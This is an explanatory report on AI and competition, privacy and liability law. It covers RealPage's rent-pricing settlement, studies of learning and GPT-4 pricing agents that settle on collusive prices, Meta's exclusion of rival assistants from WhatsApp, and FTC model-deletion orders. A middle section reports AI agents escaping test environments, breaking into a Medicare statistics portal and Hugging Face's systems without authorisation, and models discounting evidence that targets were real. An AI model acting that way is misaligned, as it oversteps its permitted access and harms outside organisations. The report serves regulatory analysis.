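*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, by the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, found that buildings with pricing software raised rents more than others in booms and cut them more in slumps, as a well-informed landlord would do without coordination. But rents were also higher where more buildings used the software, and the paper estimated that coordination added about $25 a month per flat. The White House Council of Economic Advisers put the cost at $70 a month in December 2024. The difference between the estimates shows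 how hard it is to work out what rents would have been without the software.

### The case against RealPage

The news site ProPublica exposed the software in October 2022, and tenants soon sued. The Justice Department and eight states followed on 23 August 2024. They alleged that landlords had entered unlawful agreements by giving RealPage private data, each knowing that its rivals were doing the same. They also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software, where it had about 80% of sales. The complaint quoted a landlord who called the use of other customers' data "classic price fixing". In January 2025 the department added six large landlords to the case.

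RealPage replied that landlords were free to reject its recommendations and often did, and it blamed high rents on a housing shortage. The first point matters in the Ash House example, because the scheme fails if the owners often ignore the program. But average rents can rise even if landlords reject some of the recommendations.

RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing or paying anything. The terms treat live pricing and model training differently, according to *DOJ's RealPage Settlement*, a briefing by the law firm Fenwick. When the software recommends a rent, it can use only the landlord's own data and public information. RealPage can still train its models on competing landlords' private data if the data are at least a year old, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent*. RealPage also has to turn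 off the feature that automatically accepts recommended rents, unless a landlord turns it on.

The Justice Department also barred RealPage from collecting private data through market surveys, such as calls to landlords, and from hosting discussions among landlords about pricing strategy. A court-appointed monitor will check that the company complies.

Under these terms, the program could no longer set Ash House's rent using Birch Court's discounts or upcoming vacancies, which is the information rivals would be least likely to give each other. But it could still use the rents Birch advertises, and a model trained on last year's leases could still have learned how large an increase tenants will accept. Two landlords using the same program might therefore keep getting similar recommendations.

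A judge must approve the settlement and does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. The government defended the settlement in its reply to eight public comments, published in the Federal Register as *Response of Plaintiff United States to Public Comments* (2026). *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the critics included a group that favours tougher enforcement.

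At least four landlords have made their own deals with the Justice Department. In March 2026, a judge approved the one with Greystar, the country's largest apartment manager (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*). Cortland and LivCor have also settled, and the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) set out a proposed agreement with Willow Bridge in July. Without these deals, a landlord could leave RealPage and pool its data through another program.

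LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026), and Greystar had agreed to pay the same amount the previous November. The District of Columbia and Arizona sued RealPage before the Justice Department did, and the federal settlement does not end the states' own cases.

Tenants got much more from a class action in Tennessee, in which more than two dozen companies agreed in 2025 to pay about $142 million. The judge let the main claims proceed in 2023 but held that the tenants had to show that the software's harm to competition outweighed its benefits. In an ordinary price-fixing case, they would have needed to prove only the agreement. Because so many defendants have settled, it is still unclear whether the tenants' theory would succeed at trial.

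### When programs keep prices high on their own

If Ash House and Birch Court each used a different program that relied only on public rents, they would share no data and no company would connect them. The programs might still settle on high rents, because each could learn by trial and error that when it cuts its rent, the other soon does the same and neither gains.

Economists have produced this result in simulations. Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), had simple learning programs set prices for competing sellers. The programs could see one another's past prices but had no instructions to cooperate and no way to communicate. They typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. They also learned, in effect, to punish cheating. When the researchers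 forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which would take centuries at one price change a day. Language models can be much faster. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that pricing agents built on GPT-4 reached high prices within 300 rounds. Their instructions never mentioned collusion, but small differences in the instructions changed how high the prices went.

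The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu could not see which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how often and how quickly stations adjusted their prices. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both seemed to have adopted the software. This is what one would expect if the programs had learned not to undercut each other, but it does not prove that they had. Nobody knows how common the effect is in other markets.

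Competition law can do little when pricing software raises prices without an agreement. In August 2025 a US appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had bought the same pricing software, because their licences left each hotel free to set its own prices. The FTC could try its broader power over "unfair methods of competition", which does not always require an agreement. It used this power against makers of petrol additives, but a court overturned its order in 1984 because the FTC had shown neither an agreement nor oppressive conduct.

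Some states have passed laws on pricing algorithms. Since December 2025 New York has banned landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices among them. RealPage has sued to block the law, arguing that it restricts the company's speech. Since January 2026 California has banned the use of a common pricing algorithm as part of an anticompetitive agreement in any industry, and has made such agreements easier to allege in court. Neither law is limited to software that uses private data, so both could cover some of what the RealPage settlement still allows. But both deal with software that several competitors share, so they probably wouldn't cover a separate program that learns by itself to avoid a price war.

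Lawmakers would find it hard to ban such programs without also banning ordinary competition, because a good pricing program has to react to rivals' prices. Before companies use these programs, regulators could instead test them in simulated markets, much as the economists did, and look for price cuts that make sense only as punishment.

### How Meta closed WhatsApp to its rivals

Meta added its assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in March 2025. The Italian Competition Authority opened a case that July, on the theory that Meta might be imposing the assistant on people who had only wanted a messaging app. In October Meta announced new terms for the interface that businesses use to connect to WhatsApp. From 15 January 2026, a travel agent could still use a chatbot to answer customers there, but ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia would have to leave, making Meta AI the only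 such assistant on WhatsApp.

The Italian Competition Authority reacted first. On 24 December 2025, it ordered Meta to suspend the terms at once, three weeks before they took full effect (*A576*, 2025). It had not finished its investigation, but it thought the damage to competition might be irreparable by the time it did. Brazil's competition authority later quoted a version of the terms that made an exception for users with Italian phone numbers (CADE, 2026).

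In Brazil, Luzia and another assistant, Zapia, had complained in November. CADE's investigators issued a similar order in January, but a federal court suspended it on the 22nd, according to Digital Policy Alert. Meta argued that chatbots could overload WhatsApp's systems and that their developers had other ways to reach users. In March CADE's tribunal unanimously upheld the order because it only required Meta to keep WhatsApp as it had been. The federal court later withdrew its suspension and found the order proportionate, according to Araujo and Martins (2026) in *Boletim PFE/Cade*, a bulletin from CADE's own lawyers.

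The European Commission opened its case against Meta in December 2025 and at first left Italy to the Italian regulator. In February 2026 it warned Meta that it intended to issue a temporary order (European Commission, *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures*, 2026). On 4 March Meta offered to let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee.

A fee can keep rival AI assistants off WhatsApp as effectively as a ban. If Meta charged five cents per reply and a user received 30 replies a day, the assistant's developer would owe Meta $45 a month for that user, more than twice the $20 a month that many people pay for a chatbot subscription. Meta AI would not have this problem, because Meta would be paying the fee to itself.

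Both authorities rejected the fee. Meta told CADE that the Brazilian order did not prohibit charging, and that its price was reasonable and in line with other platforms' fees. In April CADE ruled that the fee breached the order and upheld a fine of 250,000 reais (about $50,000) a day until Meta fully complied. The same month, the Commission objected to the fee and extended its case to Italy, PPC Land reports.

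On 9 June, the European Commission announced the final step, interim measures that gave Meta five working days to restore free access to WhatsApp on the terms in force before October 2025 (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026).

| Authority | First temporary order | What Meta did | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 24 December 2025 | Exempted Italian phone numbers from the ban | Closed in June, when the Commission took over |
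| Brazil | January 2026 | Appealed, then charged rivals | Order upheld, with a daily fine; investigation open |
| European Commission | 9 June 2026 | Appealed in August | No known ruling on the appeal; investigation open |

Italy lost its power over the case because a national authority must give way when the Commission takes up the same matter, as MLex's *Italy drops Meta AI probe; EU takes over case* (2026) explains. Its data protection authority lost the OpenAI case to Ireland in a similar way. In the Meta case, however, the Commission had extended its investigation before Italy closed its own, and it issued its order a day after the Italian authority announced the closure. The handover therefore did not leave Meta's conduct in Italy without a regulator, whereas the move to Ireland may have left the launch of ChatGPT without one.

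### Why the Commission did not wait

A competition case can take many years to reach a final decision. The Commission began investigating how Google favoured its own shopping service in 2010, fined the company in 2017, and won the last appeal in 2024. A small company that lost its main route to customers in 2010 would have been unlikely to survive until the fine in 2017.

AI assistants may be even harder to rescue later, because people tend to keep using the assistant they find first, especially once it has information about them. If Meta AI were the only one on WhatsApp for three years, a fine in the fourth year would not bring those users back to Luzia. Ribera (2026), the commissioner in charge of competition, made much the same argument in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* and said that regulators had been too slow in some earlier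 technology cases. The order lasts until the investigation ends or, at the latest, June 2029.

The Commission can act early by showing only that the company has broken the law "at first sight" and that there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. This was only its second temporary order since the current power took effect in 2004, after one against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019, according to *Reaching tipping point*, an article by the law firm Hausfeld. The article also notes that the Commission relied on general competition law, even though WhatsApp is subject to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's special law for the largest platforms.

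Meta's best argument is that it should not have to subsidise its competitors. In a statement quoted in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026), it complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a paid product for free, and called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". OpenAI can afford a reasonable fee, but an order that covered only small companies would have left out ChatGPT, which probably has the best chance of drawing users away from Meta AI.

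Meta also argued that its rivals did not need WhatsApp. This argument used to carry more weight in EU law, because a dominant company generally had to share its facilities only if competitors could not do without them. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU Court of Justice held that this test does not apply to a platform built for other companies to use as well. WhatsApp's business interface is such a platform. In its decision, the Commission rejected Meta's argument and its claims about technical pressure, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

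Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May, and the court has yet to rule. The appeal does not suspend the order, but a court can. This happened in 2001, according to the law firm Steptoe, after the Commission ordered the data company IMS Health to license its system for organising German pharmacy sales. If Meta wins, it will have carried its competitors' messages free of charge for months or years, and it may struggle to recover the cost. That is a drawback of acting on provisional findings, though Meta can bear such a loss much more easily than Luzia could bear losing WhatsApp.

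### Google's broken promises in France

France's competition authority had an easier job with Google because it could enforce commitments the company had already made. In 2022 Google gave the authority binding commitments to negotiate fairly with news publishers over payment for their content. In March 2024 the authority fined it €250 million for breaching several of them.

One of the breaches concerned Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. Google had trained it on publishers' content without telling them or the authority. Until September 2023, publishers also could not refuse this use without disappearing from some of Google's other services, which weakened their position in the negotiations over payment. The authority had to prove only that Google had broken its commitments, not that it had committed a new abuse of dominance. Google did not dispute the facts.

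The authority did not decide whether training a chatbot on news articles infringes publishers' rights. It imposed a single €250 million fine for all the breaches, most of which had nothing to do with AI, so the amount is a poor measure of Google's penalty over the training. Publishers gained some transparency and a way to opt out of future training, but neither would remove their articles from a model Google had already trained.

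### Speed, reach and obedience

Jurisdiction caused far less trouble in these cases than it did with Clearview, because RealPage is an American company and Meta does business through subsidiaries in Europe and Brazil. But the Commission's order applies only in the European Economic Area and CADE's only in Brazil, so neither requires Meta to admit rival assistants to WhatsApp anywhere else.

Italy's authority acted ten weeks after Meta announced its terms, and the Commission took almost eight months. As a result, rival assistants in most of the EU were shut out of WhatsApp or faced a prohibitive fee from 15 January until June. The federal settlement with RealPage came three years after ProPublica's article and refunded none of the rent tenants had already paid. The Justice Department could have asked a court for a preliminary injunction, but it would have had to show early on that it was likely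 to win, on a theory few courts had considered.

Meta's fee shows why an early order also needs a serious penalty for disobeying it. CADE's daily fine of about $50,000 is trivial for a company whose 2025 revenue was roughly $201 billion. If Meta disobeyed the Commission's order, it would risk daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or about $27 million, and a separate fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover. No penalty of either kind appears to be public.

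## AI agents that broke into outside systems

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. Responsibility is less clear when an AI agent does something its developer never asked for than it was in the WhatsApp case, where nobody disputed that Meta was responsible for the terms it wrote, which kept rival assistants out. The FTC is investigating the intrusions, and Australia, where an OpenAI agent broke into a government website, is planning a new law. No regulator or court appears to have found that any of the four companies broke existing law through these intrusions.

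### What the developers have disclosed

OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health statistics agency. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or other personal information. It was the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent entering a government website without human instruction, according to White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*.

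The public heard about other intrusions first. On 21 July OpenAI reported that an agent had escaped from a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nine days later Anthropic reported three intrusions during tests, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, and by 9 September the company had disclosed a fourth. The instructions given to Anthropic's models described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic attributed the intrusions only partly to that mistake, saying the models had also discounted evidence that the systems were real. Meta and Google also confirmed intrusions during tests, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

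The companies' own statements are the main evidence for most of these events, and some questions remain open.

| Matter | Established | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | OpenAI admits the intrusion and has apologised for reporting it late | Whether anyone committed an offence |
| Other intrusions by OpenAI's agents | OpenAI has acknowledged several, including the one at Hugging Face | Whether its agents also attacked a cryptocurrency exchange in September |
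| Anthropic, Meta and Google | Each has confirmed intrusions during tests | Whether any of them broke a law |
| FTC investigation | The FTC has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic | Its legal theory, and whether it will bring a case |

Outside researchers raised the suspicion about the exchange. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, reports that they also found undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico. If OpenAI's agents carried out the September attack, it would matter more legally than the earlier ones, because by then the company knew what its agents could do.

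### How Australia found out

OpenAI had documented the Medicare intrusion internally by 12 August, after reviewing records of its agents' tests and training. It told Australia four weeks later, in an email sent at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. The email went to an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff there opened it the following afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear about the intrusion until nine days after the email arrived.

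The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 23 September. Six days later, OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that it should have told the government promptly (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He said OpenAI would now report such incidents immediately and was introducing a system to intervene when agents were capable of unauthorised actions (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). OpenAI made these commitments within weeks of the publicity, without an order from any regulator, but they concern its internal systems, which outsiders can't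 easily check.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the prime minister's department, found that OpenAI had reported the breach too late and in the wrong way. It also criticised the government, whose procedures worked well for malicious attacks but did not help officials recognise a new kind of incident. Officials were unsure whether this incident was new, so they did not consider its wider implications early enough.

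### Duties that fall on the victim

Breach notification laws mostly bind the organisation that held the data, so they are poorly suited to a delay like this. OpenAI had to report the ChatGPT bug of 2023 because it exposed the data of OpenAI's own users. The Medicare data belonged to Services Australia, which could not report a breach it did not know about. The GDPR has the same problem because its 72-hour deadline starts only when the organisation holding the data becomes aware of the breach. Australia's reporting duty may not have applied at all, because it concerns personal information and OpenAI says its agent reached none.

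Australia's newer Cyber Security Act (Australian Government, 2024) would not have helped either. It requires businesses to report ransomware payments, but its scheme for sharing information about significant incidents is voluntary.

The Privacy Act also requires the victim of a break-in to take reasonable steps to protect the personal information it holds. If the agent had taken patients' records, the privacy commissioner could have asked whether Services Australia had secured its portal properly. That would have been fair, since a criminal might have found the same weakness, but it would not have covered the company whose agent broke in.

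The act could reach a developer more directly if its agent copied personal information. It requires organisations to collect such information by lawful and fair means, and the Clearview decision shows that it can apply to a foreign company. The privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, has argued that AI companies calling for new regulation "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already". White reports that she thinks they have largely ignored existing cybersecurity rules that plainly apply to them. Kind is right about the customer data these companies hold, but her argument is much weaker for the Medicare breach if OpenAI's account of what the agent took is correct. Her office does not appear to have announced an investigation.

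Criminal law fits the conduct best, because Australia's Criminal Code bans unauthorised access to restricted data. But Sparke Helmore points out that prosecutors must prove that a person intended the access, which is difficult if an agent acted on its own. Individuals can also sue for serious invasions of privacy, but an outsider would struggle to get evidence that the company was reckless.

Albanese initially said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). In November, a reporter asked him whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly.

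### Australia's planned law

On 10 November the government announced that it would create an AI safety regulator with the power to penalise companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One recommendation is to consider a deadline for reporting AI safety incidents, including cases where an agent misbehaves without causing a data breach. The deadline would apply to the developer, which is usually the first to know about an incident.

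Another proposal would avoid the problem of intent. A company would commit an offence if its model did something harmful and the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors could then focus on how the company tested and supervised the agent. It would be difficult to decide what counts as reasonable, because developers are still learning how the technology fails. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has also asked who will have the skills to test the models and investigate incidents.

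The review also recommended seconding staff to AI companies and encouraging the companies to set up research and safety work in Australia. This could make regulators too friendly with the companies, but the government would learn more about unreleased models. It would also gain leverage that regulators lacked with Clearview, because the companies would have staff and offices in the country. Legislation is due in 2027, so none of these duties applied to the Medicare breach.

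### What is known about the FTC's investigation

Axios first reported the American investigation on 30 September, in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). The FTC then confirmed that it was looking into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena that compels a company to hand over evidence before the agency decides whether to bring a case.

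Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) notes that these details came from one unnamed source. The same source correctly said that the FTC planned to make executives testify. Later in October, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

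The FTC has said that it is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, but it has not published a legal theory. Its request for marketing materials suggests that it is considering a deception claim, which would require comparing what the companies promised with what happened. The incident records could support either a deception or an unfairness claim. Eight states sued OpenAI the day the FTC sent its demands, but their suits are about harm to ChatGPT users.

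Ferguson also co-chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which announced in October that AI companies must immediately report and fix incidents. It was responding to what Curi describes as Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. But a task force cannot add duties to section 5, so if a company ignored the instruction, the FTC would still have to show that the company had acted deceptively or unfairly.

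### Whether section 5 covers more than promises

A deception case would depend on what each company told its customers. If a developer said it tested its agents in sealed environments, and its files showed that it knew they could reach the internet, the FTC would have a fairly conventional case. A general claim that ChatGPT is safe would be less useful to the FTC, because the agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal one without the public product's safeguards, so its behaviour does not prove the claim false.

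Winning such a case would also do little for victims like Hugging Face, because the break-in did not depend on the victim believing an advertisement. As in the chatbot cases, the developer could comply by changing only its claims.

An unfairness case could do more for outsiders, because the injured consumers need not be the company's customers. In *FTC v. Neovi*, a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the company behind a website for creating cheques had acted unfairly by doing too little to verify that users owned the accounts they drew on. Fraudsters used the site to take money from people who had never dealt with it. The company had not intended this, but the court found it sufficient that the harm was a predictable result of how the company ran its business. In a case about AI agents, that standard would be much easier to meet than the intent that criminal law requires.

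Suppose an agent on a badly isolated test enters the booking system of a chain of dental clinics and copies 40,000 patients' records. The patients could not have avoided this, because they didn't know about the test. The developer would say, correctly, that testing agents makes them safer, but the FTC could answer that the test would have been just as useful without a connection to the clinics. The patients would have a good claim to protection under section 5, even if none of them had used the developer's products.

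The known incidents are harder to fit into the test. Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, and Services Australia is a government agency, not a consumer. The FTC Act can cover harm abroad if important parts of the conduct happened in the United States, but the FTC would still need to find consumers who had suffered, or were likely to suffer, substantial injury from the breach. The FTC can sometimes treat a business such as Hugging Face as a consumer, but it usually does so when the business has bought something.

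OpenAI's delay may be easier to challenge than the intrusion, because people at the company decided when and how to tell Australia. FTC staff argued in 2022 that a company that suffers a breach may violate section 5 by keeping quiet if this prevents others from protecting themselves. The agency could try to apply that argument to a company that causes a breach. OpenAI knew about the portal's weakness for at least four weeks before it sent the email, and someone else could have exploited the weakness during that time. No court appears to have accepted this broader argument, and the FTC would again have to show a risk to consumers.

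Even a successful unfairness case would bring no fine for a first breach, and any order would have to be specific. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an order requiring LabMD, a medical testing company, to maintain a reasonable data security programme, because the order was too vague about what the company had to do. An order about agents could require a developer to disconnect certain tests from the internet, review the logs within a set number of days and tell any organisation whose systems an agent had entered. Those terms would change the developer's conduct, and an assessor could check compliance.

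Section 5 also gives developers an incentive not to look for intrusions by their own agents. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by reviewing billions of test and training runs, and its disclosures have helped bring about investigations on two continents. Unless a law on the most capable models requires such reviews, a company that never did one would have less to tell victims and fewer documents to give the FTC.

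## What regulators could impose, and what they collected

The FTC cannot fine OpenAI or Anthropic for a first breach of section 5, but it can order a company to destroy models or algorithms built with unlawfully obtained data, which could cost an AI developer much more than a fine. It has issued these model deletion orders since 2019. No regulator appears to have used one against a large general-purpose model. European data protection authorities can impose very large fines, but Ireland's has collected only about 0.5% of the €4 billion it has imposed.

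### Why deleting the data is not enough

Suppose a weight-loss app predicts how much new users will lose by averaging the results of its first four users, who lost 2, 3, 4 and 7 kilos. It predicts 4 kilos. The user who lost 7 turns out to be a child whose parents never gave consent, so the company deletes her record. The app still predicts 4 kilos. To remove her influence, the company has to recalculate the average without her, which gives 3.

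A language model has the same problem on a much larger scale. It stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts over and over. Nobody can search the finished weights for the part that came from one person. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that the standard way to remove someone's data is to take it out of the training set and train a new model from scratch. For the largest models this is often prohibitively expensive.

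Researchers have tried to find methods, known as machine unlearning, that take less computation than retraining a model without the data. Exact unlearning must produce a model statistically indistinguishable from a retrained one. Approximate unlearning allows a small difference, measured by two numbers, ε and δ. For any set of possible models, the chance that unlearning produces one of them can be at most e^ε times the chance that retraining does, plus δ, and the same limit applies with the two swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is tiny, the two chances can differ by about 10%.

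*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes exact unlearning as computationally infeasible for large language models. Bogen and colleagues write that nearly all the approximate methods with mathematical guarantees were designed for simpler models, such as those that sort pictures into cats and dogs. Even complete retraining does not control what a model produces. A model that has never seen a picture of Spider-Man might still draw something very similar by combining what it learned from other pictures.

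### The first three orders

The FTC first used the remedy in November 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, which had used Facebook users' data to train algorithms for targeting advertisements. The *Final Order* required the company to delete the data and "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part" from it. Cambridge Analytica had ten days to do this once the order took effect, and 30 days to confirm it in a sworn statement. But it had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never answered the FTC's complaint, according to The Next Web (2019). The order probably had little practical effect, though it gave the agency wording to use in later cases.

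Everalbum, the second company, was still in business. Its photo storage app, Ever, used facial recognition to group pictures of the same person. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. It also alleged that the company had promised to use facial recognition only if people chose it, but had switched it on automatically for most users. Users in the EU, Illinois, Texas and Washington did get a choice. The three states all had laws on biometric data, which suggests that such laws can influence a company before anyone enforces them.

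The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and the models it had developed from its users' pictures. The company, later renamed Paravision, said it had already done so, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*.

The third order, in March 2022, concerned Kurbo, a weight-loss app that WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) offered to children as young as eight. The app recorded their food, activity and weight. The FTC alleged that the sign-up process encouraged children to lie about their age, and that hundreds of users later changed their birth dates to show they were under 13 but kept their access. WW and Kurbo agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the illegally collected data and destroy any algorithms derived from it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's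 Personal Information* (2022) notes that algorithms were not the real issue in the case, so there may have been little to destroy.

The FTC had not always asked for deletion in similar cases. When it fined Google in 2019 for collecting children's data on YouTube, Commissioner Rohit Chopra objected that Google could keep the value the data had added to its predictive algorithm. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes how Chopra and another commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, then promoted deletion as a remedy. The agency later used it against several other companies, including Rite Aid.

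According to Kaminski's Jotwell review *AI Disgorgement or AI Recalls* (2025), the legal scholar Christina Lee argues that the Rite Aid order was closer to a product recall, because the system was dangerous in use, whereas the earlier orders took away the proceeds of unlawful data collection. The distinction is useful for chatbots because a recall would not require the FTC to trace unlawful data through a model's training, and it could start with a repair or a warning, as recalls of other products do.

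### Who checks that a model is gone

The FTC relies mostly on the company to confirm that it has destroyed a model. In reply to a public comment on the Everalbum settlement, the FTC said the company had to provide sworn statements, keep records and file a compliance report. A false sworn statement can lead to prosecution. But an employee can copy a model's files in minutes, and an outsider who cannot see the company's computers cannot reliably rule out a copy.

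Verification is even harder if the company keeps the model and says it has removed certain data from it. An inspector could prompt the model for the removed information, but if the model doesn't produce it, the developer might only have added a filter. The information could still be in the weights, and a differently worded prompt might retrieve it. An inspector would learn more from the training records of a replacement model, which should show what data the company used.

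The OkCupid case shows how much can remain unknown even after a company reports deleting data and models. In 2014 the dating site gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company that OkCupid's founders had invested in. In April 2026 Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) points out that Clarifai did not say how long it had used those models. It is also unclear whether other companies have models derived from them.

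### Why large models have escaped

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because a company must destroy a model if any of its training data was unlawful. The rule seems reasonable for a face recognition system built mainly from photos people expected the company to delete. It would be much harsher for a chatbot trained on trillions of words if a few thousand of them came from an illegally copied medical forum. The developer might lose a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and millions of people would lose a service that had nothing to do with the forum.

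The legal basis for model deletion is also uncertain. FTC officials have compared deletion to disgorgement, in which a wrongdoer gives up unlawful profits, but courts require disgorgement to be proportionate to those profits. Wilf-Townsend found in 2025 that no court had yet ruled on model deletion. Cambridge Analytica did not contest its order, and the other companies settled. A large AI developer would almost certainly contest an order to delete its main product.

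He proposes that courts consider how far the company was at fault, who would suffer from the deletion, and whether a milder remedy would work. But two of the milder options, unlearning and output filters, have limits that Bogen and colleagues describe. A regulator could instead order a developer to exclude the data from its next model and retire the old one by a fixed date. Developers train new models regularly, so this would cost them much less than immediate destruction. The order would also have to cover new models trained on the old model's answers, or some of the data's influence could survive.

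The FTC is now less interested in deletion of any kind. In March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletion orders "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he did not rule them out. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, noted that the agency had just settled with OkCupid without requiring any deletion. Its $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data did not require any either.

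### Refunds after the AMG ruling

For decades, federal courts let the FTC recover consumers' money under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, although the section mentions only injunctions. In April 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously held in *AMG Capital Management*, a case about payday loans, that section 13(b) did not authorise such awards, and overturned an order for $1.27 billion. The FTC can still seek refunds through its slower administrative process, or directly in court if a company has broken certain rules. Otherwise it depends largely on what companies agree to pay.

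Model deletion seems to have survived the Supreme Court's ruling because it is an instruction about future conduct, not a payment. Kaminski suspects that some commissioners developed it partly to replace the powers the FTC was losing. The timing only partly supports this, since the agency had ordered deletion against Cambridge Analytica and proposed it for Everalbum before the ruling.

The limits on what the FTC can collect produce odd differences between cases. Kurbo and Disney paid because Congress allows civil penalties for breaking the rule on children's data. OkCupid, accused of giving away millions of adults' photos, paid nothing. Refunds matter more when victims have lost money or suffered serious harm. *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026) describes a recent case about distributing non-consensual intimate images, in which the FTC won an injunction but could not get what "would have been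 millions of dollars in compensation" for the victims. Both commissioners have asked Congress to restore the power the agency lost in *AMG*, and Ferguson says he has been asking since 2023.

### Ireland's €4 billion

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies, so its accounts are the best place to compare fines imposed with fines paid. Its *Fines* page lists €4.038 billion in fines up to 20 April 2026. The commission had collected about €20 million of that, including €17 million from one fine on Meta. Eleven fines totalling just over €4 billion, on Meta, WhatsApp (owned by Meta), TikTok and LinkedIn, were under appeal.

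Under Irish law, a company does not have to pay until a court has confirmed the fine, and an appeal stops collection. The low total therefore does not show that the companies are defying the authority, the way Clearview has defied several others. If the appeals fail, the companies can easily afford to pay. But appeals can take years. WhatsApp's €225 million fine, imposed in August 2021, was still under appeal in April 2026.

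Annual figures can make collection look even worse than it is. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) reported that the authority had imposed more than €530 million in 2025 and collected €125,000 of it. RTÉ (2026) reported that less than 10% of the €785,000 in fines for 2020 had been paid, but the authority lists all of its 2020 fines as collected. The press figures probably count only payments made during the year, while many organisations paid later. Hospitals, schools and councils usually pay their small fines eventually.

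Other legal systems do more to secure a fine during an appeal. The Rome court that suspended OpenAI's fine made the company guarantee the full amount, and a company that appeals a European Commission competition fine normally has to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. A guarantee makes little difference for Meta, but it could matter for a start-up that may go bankrupt before its appeal ends.

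### Amazon's fine

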